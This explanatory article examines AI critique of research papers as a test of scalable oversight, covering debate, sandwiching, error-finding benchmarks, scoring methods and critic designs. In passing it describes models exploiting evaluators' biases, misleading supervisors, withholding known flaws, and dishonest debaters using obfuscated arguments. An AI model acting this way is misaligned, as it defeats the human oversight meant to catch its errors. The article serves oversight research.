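# AI-generated critique of research papers as a test of scalable oversight

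## What scalable oversight is and why research papers might test it

Scalable oversight is a family of methods that let people, or weaker AI models that people trust, supervise AI work they could not reliably evaluate unaided. Testing whether these methods work has been difficult. One way to test them is to have an AI system critique scientific papers and compare its criticisms with later evidence, such as an author's withdrawal of the paper, another laboratory's failure to replicate the result, a specialist's confirmation of the mistake, or a counterexample.

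### Judging work that exceeds the judge

Developers train language models partly on human judgement. People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model (a reward model) often learns to predict those ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that score well. This assumes that people can tell good work from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how far that assumption holds. A person can demonstrate some tasks for the model to imitate. A person cannot do others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. For a third kind of task, a person can do neither, because the answer is too hard to follow or its flaw is too subtle to notice.

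A judge who misses flaws does more harm than one who is merely noisy. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that a model under careless evaluation might learn to give answers that look good but have systematic flaws exploiting the evaluator's biases. Training then removes the errors people catch but leaves, or even rewards, the ones they miss. The same problem arises after training, when someone has to decide whether to rely on the model's output. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) says that supervision has to stay reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance, including when a model knows things its supervisors don't or is trying to mislead them.

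### Critique and debate

In critique, an AI critic reads a piece of work and raises objections, each pointing out a flaw, and a judge considers them when evaluating the work. The judge may be a person or a weaker model. The method rests on the assumption that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it, much as a programmer can confirm a bug faster than find it. Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, ran an early test of this assumption on summaries of short texts. People who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The researchers also checked whether models' ability to explain a flaw was catching up with their ability to tell that an answer had one, and found no clear trend. The absence of objections is therefore weak evidence that a piece of work is sound, because the model may have information about a problem that it doesn't include in its critique.

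Debate adds an opponent. Two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each AI only for winning. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One AI says Alaska. The other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might change sides at every step, and would see only the line of argument that two strong opponents chose to pursue, not the full list of considerations. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can't evaluate a champion program's move, but can watch two such programs finish the game and count the score.

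Oversight by debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues said that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question, and their general argument was an analogy from complexity theory. A judge limited to quick checks can, alone, supervise answers to problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. By watching an optimally played debate, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that theorists believe is far larger and that includes perfect play in board games of limited length. This guarantee does not extend to real judges and models, and experimental results are mixed, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

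An AI that lists a paper's faults is doing critique, which amounts to the first turn of a debate with no reply. The lack of a reply matters because an objection can be fluent, specific and wrong, and a judge who couldn't have found the alleged flaw without help may not be able to tell whether the objection is right.

Research on scalable oversight often refers to a red team, a group that attacks a system so that its defenders, the blue team, learn where it fails. In an oversight experiment, the red team typically produces flawed or deceptive work, and the blue team tries to catch it with AI help.

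### Sandwiching

A test of oversight needs a task that the judge cannot do alone, or the AI's help would make no difference. The experimenter also needs to know the right answer to score the result. Everyday tasks tend to be ones the judge can do alone, while the right answers to superhuman tasks tend to be unknown.

The standard way around this is "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and which Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed into a research design. The experimenter picks a task at which the model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then use the technique under study to try to get reliable work out of the model, without consulting experts or anything experts have written. Experts are involved only at the end, when they grade the results. In Cotra's example, people with no clinical training try to get a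 language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. The model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, but also on a lot of debunked research and social media posts, and the non-experts must separate the reliable material from the rest.

A full programme of this kind has two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust the model until they are convinced that it does the task well, and the experts then check whether it does. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight technique and repeat the inner loop. The aim is a technique reliable enough for the inner loop to succeed on the first attempt, because no expert will be able to check the result when the system is superhuman.

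Bowman and colleagues ran a much reduced version. Their participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words, for which participants had five minutes. Participants using the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

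These figures come from four people per task. Each group started with five, but the researchers excluded one participant from each for doing too well unaided (84% against 57% for the others on MMLU, 89% against 49% on QuALITY). The exclusions are defensible, because under this design someone who outperforms the model no longer counts as a non-expert. They also show how narrow the gap was between non-experts and experts. On QuALITY, a reading test, the gap existed only because of the time limit; college-educated adults can answer those questions if they have half an hour to read the story.

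Language models have since become too capable for exam questions like these to be a good test, so experimenters have to look harder for suitable tasks. For the 2026 debate study, the researchers wrote by hand 100 pairs of true and false claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) includes instructions for a model to invent wrong but plausible solutions to maths problems, preferably with conceptual errors rather than arithmetic slips. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues collected worked solutions in which experts had marked the errors, so an experimenter can check whether a critic found the actual mistake or only guessed that something was wrong. This material is useful, but it has to be specially made, and an invented mistake may not resemble a real one made by a competent person.

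### What papers offer

Research papers already exist in large numbers, and they are long. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) assembled 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals for *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. The manuscripts averaged 8,820 words, and about three quarters of the papers came with source code, in one case more than 8,000 files. Following the reasoning in such papers takes expertise, so a judge from outside the field is at a real disadvantage even without a five-minute limit.

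Published papers also fairly often contain errors that reviewers missed. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as faulty formulas, miscalculations and contradictions, in 2,500 papers that leading AI conferences and a journal had accepted. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue. The study's own authors reviewed 316 of the flags and confirmed 263. Those flags came from 60 papers chosen because the checker had already found something potentially serious in them, so the confirmation rate may not hold for the whole collection. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, with 86 classed as substantive.

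Experiments also show that reviewers miss many errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a trial in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three articles and sent them to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Between 418 and 522 reviewers read each article, and on average they spotted 2.6 to 3 of the nine errors. Short training courses helped only modestly, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). *The Peer Review Process* describes a similar study from 1998 in which no reviewer found more than five of eight added errors.

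Reviewers are busy, and they would immediately recognise many of the errors they miss if somebody pointed to the right line. Papers are therefore a better test of overseeing work that people cannot check with reasonable time and effort than of overseeing work that people cannot understand at all. The first problem still matters, and critique ought to help most with it.

The strongest reason for using papers is that later events sometimes show which ones were wrong. Margalida and Colomer (2016), in *Improving the peer-review process and editorial quality*, studied corrections in three leading journals and found that the typical delay before a correction was 136 days in *Science* and a little over 230 in *Nature* and *PNAS*. A correction can serve as a label, meaning outside evidence against which to score an objection. Cotra's sandwich design relies on a person who knows more than the model,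 and such people are getting harder to find, since by Kim and colleagues' ratings AI critics already rival good human reviewers. Later events, such as an author finding a hole in a proof or a replication failing, can provide a label even when nobody knows more than the critic. But most flawed papers probably never receive a correction, and some corrections only fix an author's details or a reference.

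Reviewers' decisions to accept or reject a paper are easy to obtain but make poor labels. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same submissions. In both 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An AI could also match such decisions closely without finding any of the papers' actual faults. Kim and colleagues instead scored each criticism separately, with each addressing one specific aspect of the paper.

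Research papers also urgently need oversight now. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* that human peer review cannot keep up with the influx of AI-assisted science. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) similarly concludes that trustworthy evaluation is harder to scale than producing research.

### Who has proposed the test

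The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has come close to asking for tests of scalable oversight that use research papers. It leads the Alignment Project, an international fund that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round and is now closed to applications, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of the fund's research agenda, AISI asks for datasets of problems that are realistic stand-ins for future alignment problems, such as those that might arise when AI systems do research and development, and on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse. It also asks for a benchmark of reward models that judge research advice, with evidence that scores don't simply rise with general progress in AI. A third request in the agenda is for debate questions on which a dishonest AI could keep an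 honest one from efficiently pointing out its mistakes, a known weakness of debate called "obfuscated arguments". These requests don't mention published papers, though criticism of a paper can naturally be read as a kind of research advice.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), four AISI researchers warn that AI agents doing safety research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that the next AI system is safe, even if no agent is sabotaging the work. Much of this research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what a set of results implies. They suggest studying these tasks through two kinds of substitute with known answers. The first is tasks that an expert can check but a non-expert can't,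 as in sandwiching. The second is research that people completed after the model's training data ends, so the outcome is known but the model hasn't seen it. They also propose an exercise in which a red team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and a blue team tries to find them with AI assistance.

That is the closest thing to a founding proposal, and it takes up a few lines in a list of ideas for future work. It concerns errors hidden on purpose and leaves out the retractions and failed replications that ordinary science already produces. People who have used those had aims other than testing scalable oversight. The Black Spatula Project, an open initiative to find out how many errors language models can detect in scientific papers, began after a simple arithmetic mistake in one paper led many people to throw out their black plastic kitchen utensils. *When AI Co-Scientists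 Fail* introduced SPOT, a set of 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to have prompted a correction or retraction, as a test of automated verification. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* used withdrawn preprints to evaluate models as "manuscript quality checkers". *SciReview*, in which experts insert conceptual errors into research write-ups, is presented as a test of scientific reliability.

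The idea of testing oversight on papers therefore combines the theory of critique and debate, Cotra's sandwiching proposal, AISI's requests and work on catching bad science, which don't fit together perfectly. The error-finding benchmarks mostly measure whether a critic can locate a known mistake, while a sandwiching experiment measures whether the critic helps a judge who could not have found the mistake reach a better decision. A critic could do well on the benchmarks without improving the judge's decision.

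## From a paper to a score: how objections are matched and counted

To score a critic, an experimenter chooses papers with known errors and has the critic write objections to them. The experimenter then splits the objections into single claims, compares each claim with the labeled errors, and counts the matches. Decisions at each step can change the score by more than the difference between two good critics' scores.

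Each label has to be specific enough to compare with an objection. Authors who withdraw a preprint often say only that it contains mistakes, which is too vague. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* uses 1,225 of 6,018 preprints that their authors withdrew over critical errors. It excludes most of the others because the withdrawal notice did not identify the error.

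The experimenter also decides how much the critic may write, since a critic that objects to everything will eventually flag any error. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of errors planted in machine-learning papers, allowed each critic at most ten excerpts, ranked by importance. It also capped the length of each excerpt so that a critic could not succeed by highlighting the whole paper. The best model, GPT-5, found 9% of the planted errors with its top-ranked excerpt and 39% with all ten.

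### Why verdicts are not enough

The simplest score compares the critic's overall verdict on a paper, such as accept or reject, with what later happened to the paper. If the collection contains only withdrawn papers, a critic that calls every paper unsound gets a perfect score. Including sound papers prevents this, but a critic can still reach a correct verdict based on wrong objections.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, which introduced SPOT, includes a case study of a mathematics paper that its authors had withdrawn over a gap in their core arguments. An expert examined the objections that two models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised to the paper. Both models objected only to Section 3, the one part that the gap did not affect. A verdict of "unsound" would have been correct, even though the expert found no genuine error among the models' objections.

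Counting objections also doesn't test whether any particular one is right. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) paired high-quality machine-learning papers with low-quality ones, as judged by citations, awards and review scores. The best system wrote more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs. The number of comments therefore carries some information about quality, but a system could get this result without any particular comment being right. The same is true of forecasts that a finding will fail to replicate, which researchers can grade with the Brier score (the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome).

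For this reason Kim and colleagues scored each objection separately. They split the human reviews by hand, following the reviewers' own bullet points and numbering, and had the AI reviewers write separate items, each with a claim and supporting quotations. The way a review is split affects its score, because the experts were to mark an item incorrect if any component was wrong. An objection that bundles four complaints would therefore be marked incorrect if any one of them was wrong. Automatic splitting introduces further mistakes. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of AI peer reviewers, only 42% of the statements that the software extracted as claims about a paper's novelty were actually claims about novelty.

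### What counts as a match

SPOT counts an objection as a match only if the critic reports the right location (a section, figure, equation or table) and a language model confirms that the critic's description and the label refer to the same error. The language model does not assess whether the error is real or serious.

Requiring a critic to name the location of the known error can rule out a good objection. If equation 4 has the wrong sign and theorem 2 depends on it, a critic may show that theorem 2 is false without naming equation 4. Jayaram and colleagues therefore had an AI grader decide whether any issue in the critic's report was logically equivalent to the known error, and a team member checked every grade. Of 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT, a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% and their Paper Assistant Tool found 89.7%.

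They list these results next to 21.1%, the best recall in the original SPOT experiments, but warn that the numbers aren't directly comparable because the grader was different. The later test also used newer models and left out duplicated images, while the 21.1% covers all of SPOT's errors. It is therefore impossible to tell from these three numbers how much of the improvement came from better critics.

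Kim and colleagues' data show the effect of the matching rule on its own. They sorted pairs of objections into four grades:

- The objections concern different parts of the paper.
- They concern the same part but make different criticisms.
- They make the same criticism of the same part, with different evidence.
- They also share the evidence, and are close to paraphrases.

If two reviewers object to Figure 2, one because it lacks error bars and the other because of its colours, they agree on the part of the paper but not on the criticism. Three AI reviewers together covered 83% of the human reviewers' objections when a match required only the same part of the paper, and 46% when it also required the same criticism.

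Xi and colleagues used a fairly lenient rule. They compared the critic's excerpt with the passages that the planted error affected, using

similarity = 1 − (word edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

and accepted a match if the similarity was above 0.5 or an AI judge said that the excerpt corresponded to the error. The critic returned only excerpts, so it got credit for pointing to the right passage whatever it believed was wrong there. That makes sense for a tool that tells a busy reviewer where to look. It is generous as a test of oversight, because a judge who can't see the flaw unaided needs the explanation too.

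Even with a fixed written rule, the score depends heavily on the choice of judge. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* used two AI judges to check whether any of o3's objections to each of 245 withdrawn papers was exactly the problem that the paper's authors had given for withdrawing it. The share of papers in which o3 was counted as finding the problem was 80.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, 50.2% with another copy of o3 as judge, and 48.2% when both had to agree. In one case, o3 had reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation, while the withdrawal notice mentioned an error in equation 13. Gemini rated it "extremely likely" that these were the same equation.

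Changing the judge affected the critics' ranking less than their scores. Of the five models tested, o3 came first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last under both judges, though the order in between changed. Scores from such a benchmark are therefore better evidence of how critics compare than of what share of fatal errors each one finds.

### Precision, recall and repeated runs

After matching, the experimenter has three counts. True positives (TP) are objections that match a known error, false positives (FP) are objections that match none, and false negatives (FN) are known errors that the critic missed. The standard scores are

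precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

A critic's output varies from run to run, so researchers often report a further score for repeated attempts:

pass@K = (known errors found in at least one of K runs) / (all known errors)

SPOT ran each model eight times on each paper and averaged the results over 1,000 random draws of K runs from the eight. o3's average score rose from 18.4% with one run to 37.8% with four.

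The formula for pass@K does not count false positives, so it leaves out the work of checking the output of extra runs. Jayaram and colleagues describe a model that lists ten possible problems per run and has a 10% chance per run of including the critical error. After ten runs, an overseer has about 100 proposed problems to check. If the runs are independent, the chance that the critical error is among them is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An overseer with limited time may well do better with one run of a more careful critic.

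Runs of the same model are also not independent. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that running the same model three times did not turn up additional errors. The best single system caught 71 of the errors, while all the systems combined caught 93. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found 71.6% recall for the best of six models and 83.3% for all six combined. In both cases, the reader of the combined output also has more false objections to sort through.

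Writing more objections doesn't always lower precision. On a benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from their study, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 27% to 42% when they raised its limit from five objections to fifteen, and its precision went from 94% to 95%. Precision here meant the share of objections that an AI judge rated correct, significant and well supported, whether or not a human reviewer had made the same point. This measure differs from TP / (TP + FP), which is also called precision.

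### Errors that nobody has labelled

The two kinds of precision can differ greatly. Suppose a critic makes five objections to each of 100 papers, and each paper has one known error. If 40 of the 500 objections each match a different known error, recall is 40/100, or 40%, and measured precision is 40/500, or 8%.

A precision of 8% means that 40 of the critic's 500 objections match a label. The other 460 match none, but some may still be correct. If experts read them and find that 30% describe real errors, that adds 138 true objections, and the true precision is (40 + 138)/500, or 35.6%.

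Recall changes too. If the 138 errors are all different, the papers contain at least 238 errors, and the critic found 178 of them, or 75%. This figure overstates the critic's recall, because the count includes those 138 errors only because the critic found them, and it still omits errors that everyone missed. The original 40% is fairer for comparing critics, as long as readers remember that it is a share of the labelled errors, not of all the errors in the papers.

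Experts can check a random sample of the 460 unmatched objections instead of reading them all. If they check 100 and find 30 real errors, the true precision probably lies between 27% and 44%. Even sampling takes a lot of expert time, and many researchers skip it. SPOT treated its labels as exhaustive and counted every unmatched objection as false. It defended this with case studies of two papers, in which experts found one real error missing from the labels, a surface area in square centimetres that should have been in square metres. Two papers are too few to show how often unmatched objections are correct, and the models that wrote those objections date from spring 2025.

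Later evidence suggests that the assumption is no longer safe. Of the AI objections that no human reviewer had raised, the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study judged 82% correct, compared with 84% of those that a human had also raised. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) matched its outputs against a list of limitations drawn from peer reviews and later citations. In a check of 100 outputs that matched nothing on the list, 67 were classed as valid concerns and 13 as incorrect. Forty of the 67 had failed to match because they were more specific than the listed limitations.

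Scoring can also count valid objections as false alarms outside peer review. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) induced false claims in AI-written answers and tested whether AI judges flagged them. When people examined 25 flags that the scoring had counted as false alarms, they found that 22 were valid detections of some other error, two came from mistakes in the labels and one was unclear. None was a genuine false alarm, though with only 25 cases the true share could be as high as about 12%.

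Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, distinguish precision measured against a list of labels from the share of criticisms that are true. Litvak declined to report precision. The system that caught 71 planted errors made 512 comments. The original psychology papers also had flaws, so nobody knows how many of the other comments were right.

Unlabelled errors can also lower recall when the experimenter limits the number of objections. A critic that uses three of its ten excerpts on real mistakes in the original paper has only seven left for the planted one. Xi and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by using papers accepted at a leading conference, but this is weak protection, given how many mistakes Bianchi and colleagues found in accepted papers.

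When labels are missing, a judge can read the paper and decide directly whether each objection is true. The researchers who tested o3 on withdrawn papers did this with the same two AI judges. o3's average precision was 55.0% according to Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36.9% according to the o3 judge, and 29.5% when an objection counted as true only if both judges accepted it. The researchers had no expert answers to compare these figures with, so it is unclear how accurate the judges were.

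### Papers that are only presumed sound

Measuring how often a critic raises false alarms requires material with no errors in it. A paper that hasn't been corrected or retracted may still be flawed, and so may the unaltered passages of a paper with a planted error. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that an objection to such a passage may be a false alarm or may identify a real flaw, and that only an expert can tell which.

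False alarms matter more when serious errors are rare. Suppose a critic reports a fatal flaw in 80% of the papers that have one and in 10% of the papers that don't. If half the papers in a test have a fatal flaw, 89% of the critic's reports are right. If one paper in twenty has such a flaw, only 30% are right. A benchmark made up entirely of flawed papers can't be used to calculate that 30%, because it has no sound papers on which to measure the false alarm rate.

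In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often AI critics raise false alarms. They gave each critic unaltered copies of 30 recent preprints in astrophysics and machine learning. Because the preprints might contain real errors, they had software and AI judges classify each clear objection as a confirmed issue, a false positive or ambiguous. The judges read the cited paper if the objection was about a citation, and a program ran the calculation if it was about a number. Most of the critics had false-positive rates below 10%.

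This is much better than treating every objection to an unaltered paper as false, but two features probably make the rates look low. First, an AI model selected only the clear objections, leaving out those that were tentative or open to interpretation. Second, the researchers checked objections about mathematics, the largest source of false positives, with a module from Skepthical, their own AI reviewer and one of the systems in the comparison. A mistake that Skepthical makes as a critic could also pass its check. A more reliable measurement would use passages that experts had verified as correct, such as a proof that a computer has checked line by line.

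### When an AI does the matching

Kim and colleagues compared reviewers using 65,704 pairs of objections, far too many for people to read, so the team used GPT-5.4 to judge which pairs matched. An AI matcher sometimes misses real matches or accepts false ones. Its sensitivity is the share of real matches it recognises, and its specificity is the share of non-matches it rejects. Researchers estimate both by comparing the matcher's judgements with people's on a small sample.

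In such a check, Xi and colleagues' matcher agreed with human annotators on 62 of 63 hits and 184 of 190 misses. These figures leave out 32 cases on which the annotators disagreed with each other, presumably the hardest ones. Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of three models from different companies, which was unanimous in 93.5% of its decisions. All three models could still make the same mistake, and the researchers compared the results with a human annotator's on only one paper.

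If the sensitivity and specificity are known, simple algebra can correct the overall match rate. The rate that the matcher reports consists of real matches it recognised plus non-matches it wrongly accepted:

apparent rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and comes from the study of medical screening tests:

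true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 real matches (87.1% sensitivity) and rejected 91 of 94 non-matches (96.8% specificity) on 164 pairs that Kim and colleagues had labelled by hand. Correcting for these error rates changes an apparent match rate of 10% to (0.10 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1), or about 8.1%, and an apparent rate of 50% to about 56%. The two kinds of mistake cancel at a rate of about 20%. Below that, false matches outnumber missed ones, so the apparent rate is too high. The correction cut the overlap between pairs of human reviewers from 6.0% to 3.4% and left the overlap between different AI reviewers at about 21%.

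In the worked example, the critic's 500 objections produced 40 matches, an apparent rate of 8%. If a matcher with GPT-5.4's error rates had found them, the corrected rate would be about 5.7%, or 29 real matches, and recall would fall from 40% to about 29%. Critics that make many objections benefit most from a matcher's mistakes. If those mistakes are independent and each wrong objection has a 3.2% chance of a false match, a critic that makes five wrong objections to a paper has about a 15% chance of getting credit for the known error by accident, and a critic that makes twenty has about a 48% chance.

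The correction depends heavily on a few labelled cases. If GPT-5.4 had wrongly accepted six of the 94 non-matches instead of three, the apparent 10% would become 4.5% instead of 8.1%. The formula is also valid only if the matcher is as accurate on other pairs as on the labelled sample. Kim and colleagues' sample contained no pairs of human objections, but they applied the correction to such pairs, where it made a large difference. More than a quarter of the non-matches in the sample were near misses (different criticisms of the same part of a paper). These are much rarer among pairs of human objections, so the matcher may make fewer false matches there and the correction may be too large. Kim and colleagues estimate that the overlap between human reviewers is between 0% and 7.7%, after accounting for uncertainty in the matcher's error rates and variation between papers.

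## How AI critics of papers are built

Most critics run on general-purpose language models. They differ in how often they call the model, what files and tools it can use, and how they turn its output into a final list of objections.

### One call or many

The simplest critic makes one call to a language model, giving it the whole paper and asking for a list of errors. This takes little compute and works fairly well with current models. But checking a difficult proof takes a lot of written reasoning, and Jayaram and colleagues point out that a whole paper can easily need more than fits in one call. A single call is also more likely to accept a difficult claim without checking it. In a paper on dual Banach spaces, a topic in functional analysis, one call to Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted a false claim about a class of linear maps. Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which makes many coordinated calls to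 the same model, constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

The obvious remedy is to make several independent calls and pool the objections. Take again the critic that lists ten possible problems per pass and has a 10% chance of including the critical error. Its chance of finding the error within n passes is 1 − 0.9ⁿ:

| Passes | Chance of finding the error | Objections to read |
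|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 |
| 5 | 41% | 50 |
| 10 | 65% | 100 |
| 22 | 90% | 220 |

The first pass adds 10 percentage points and the tenth adds only 3.9, but each adds ten objections. A reader who spends five minutes on each objection would need about 18 hours for all 220.

Real gains are smaller than the formula predicts. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in one pass. The formula predicts about 56% after four passes, but o3 found 37.8%. The formula assumes that all errors are equally hard to find. If o3 had found the same 18.4% every time, extra passes would have added nothing. The actual result is about halfway between these extremes.

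Combining different models helps less than one might expect. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was only about as informative as two independent judges, because the models made many of the same mistakes.

Pooling works better if the results are filtered. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes and checks mathematical proofs. To label a new proof, DeepSeek runs the checker many times. When a run reports a problem, further calls check whether it exists, and the report counts only if most of them confirm it. Like oversight by critique, this assumes that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

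### Agents that open the files

A critic that sees only the manuscript can't tell whether the code does what the paper describes. Kim and colleagues therefore built their AI reviewers as agents, models that can use software tools over many steps. Each agent got a folder with the manuscript, figures, supplementary files and any submitted code. It could run commands, edit files and search the web, but the researchers blocked the publisher's sites to keep it from finding the published version or the reviews. In its objections, the agent could quote the code and outside sources as well as the paper.

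One paper presented a molecular simulation method that repeatedly solves a matrix equation. The agent found the line of code that solves the equation and noticed that it had no safeguard for a nearly singular matrix, which can make the solution fail. In its objection, the agent reported that a small test on a singular matrix had crashed, and it quoted a warning from the software's documentation. A critic reading only the text could have suspected this problem but not demonstrated it. Experts praised this kind of code inspection in 28 of their 132 comments on the AI reviewers' strengths. One expert admitted to not doing it regularly because it takes so much time.

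More files can also exceed what the model can hold. The agent then summarises what it has read so far, and the summary can leave out something important. The agent may then criticise the paper for lacking something it contains. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution had not corrected a known bias in climate models, but the paper describes that correction in an equation and several lines of text. Mistakes of this kind account for 37 of the experts' 260 comments on weaknesses.

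### Dividing the paper

Another way to stay within the model's limits is to give each call a narrower job. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, divided the work by type of problem when they reviewed 22,977 submissions to AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Their system makes separate calls to examine a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, and each call receives the results of the earlier ones. The model can run Python code to examine evaluations and correctness, and search the web to examine significance. The system then drafts a review, criticises the draft for unsupported claims, and revises it. Reviewing all the submissions took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

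This system found 63.9% of 783 planted errors, while a single prompt found 42.9%. The comparison measured only recall, so it does not show how many more false objections the longer process produced. The final review also left out some correct objections. The call that examined significance caught 53% of the planted errors of that type, but the final review mentioned only 45%.

*PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma et al., 2026) compared three critic designs on papers with planted errors. Fast mode is a single pass over the paper. Standard mode reviews each section separately, but gives every call a shared summary of the whole paper. In Deep mode, a planner sets specific tasks for each section, a retriever gathers evidence (from the web if necessary), and specialist agents carry out the checks. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed papers with errors planted by o4-mini, recall was 35.1% in Fast mode, 48.4%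 in Standard and 57.3% in Deep.

The shared summary helps catch errors that are visible only when one section is compared with another. Removing it from Standard mode cut recall on these errors from 56.5% to 46.4%. Deep mode had higher recall but also raised a larger number of trivial objections. For one paper, these included a request for the exact version of the code and a complaint about missing venue details in the references.

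### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

The Paper Assistant Tool divides a paper by topic and spends more computation on the harder parts. It works in four steps:

1. A segmenter groups the pages into segments with a common theme, such as theory or experiments. A segment's pages need not be consecutive, and segments can overlap.
2. The segmenter gives each segment a compute budget, which is larger for denser and more complex material.
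3. Deep-review agents check the segments. Each agent concentrates on one segment but receives the full paper, so it can look up a definition or assumption from elsewhere.
4. A synthesis agent combines the reports, removes duplicates, and uses Google Search to catch invented references and theorems. It then writes the final review.

The review lists errors and suggested improvements but does not rate the paper. An early version, for a theoretical computer science conference, checked only for mathematical and logical errors. Google then extended it for a machine-learning conference, where it also had to check for confounding factors and missing experiments.

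This design addresses both problems with simple pooling. Independent calls may all focus on the same section, while the segmenter makes sure that every part is covered. Pooling also produces a long, repetitive list, which the synthesis agent shortens. The tool found far more errors in corrected and retracted papers than a single call did, but Jayaram and colleagues did not test the steps separately, so it is unclear how well each one works. They also did not give the single call an equal amount of computation or report precision for that test. A search can expose a made-up reference, but it is much less useful for checking an objection to a new proof.

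### Making critics more critical

Language models often write reviews that are too generous, and developers have tried to correct this with prompts and training. Tu and colleagues had a model write an ordinary review, gave it a separate report on possible errors, and told it to revise the review wherever the manuscript supported a criticism. Scores fell for both original papers and flawed ones. With GPT-5 as reviewer, the average score out of 10 fell from 7.27 to 6.93 for the original papers and from 6.63 to 6.45 for papers into which GPT-5 had inserted errors, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.64 to 0.48 points. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as reviewer, the gap grew slightly, from 0.42 to 0.50. A harsher critic is therefore not necessarily better at telling good papers from bad ones.

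Training can reward a critic for finding particular errors. An influential early example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to critique computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code, described each bug, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train the critic by reinforcement learning. The inserted bugs made ranking easier because the contractors knew what a good critique should mention. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse.

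Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs, but also contained more nitpicks and invented bugs. The researchers handled this by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model score + length setting × number of highlighted passages

Raising the length setting makes the critique more thorough but also produces more false alarms. The researchers could choose the balance between the two but did not know which balance would be best for overseeing another model.

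Rewarding a critic for the number of objections it makes would encourage it to raise doubtful ones. Suppose a critic earns one point for each correct objection and loses c points for each wrong one. An objection with probability p of being correct adds p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p > c/(1 + c). If the penalty is one point, the critic gains on average only from objections that are more likely right than wrong, but without a penalty it gains from any objection that has some chance of being right. Rewarding severity without checking it similarly encourages the critic to call small flaws fatal.

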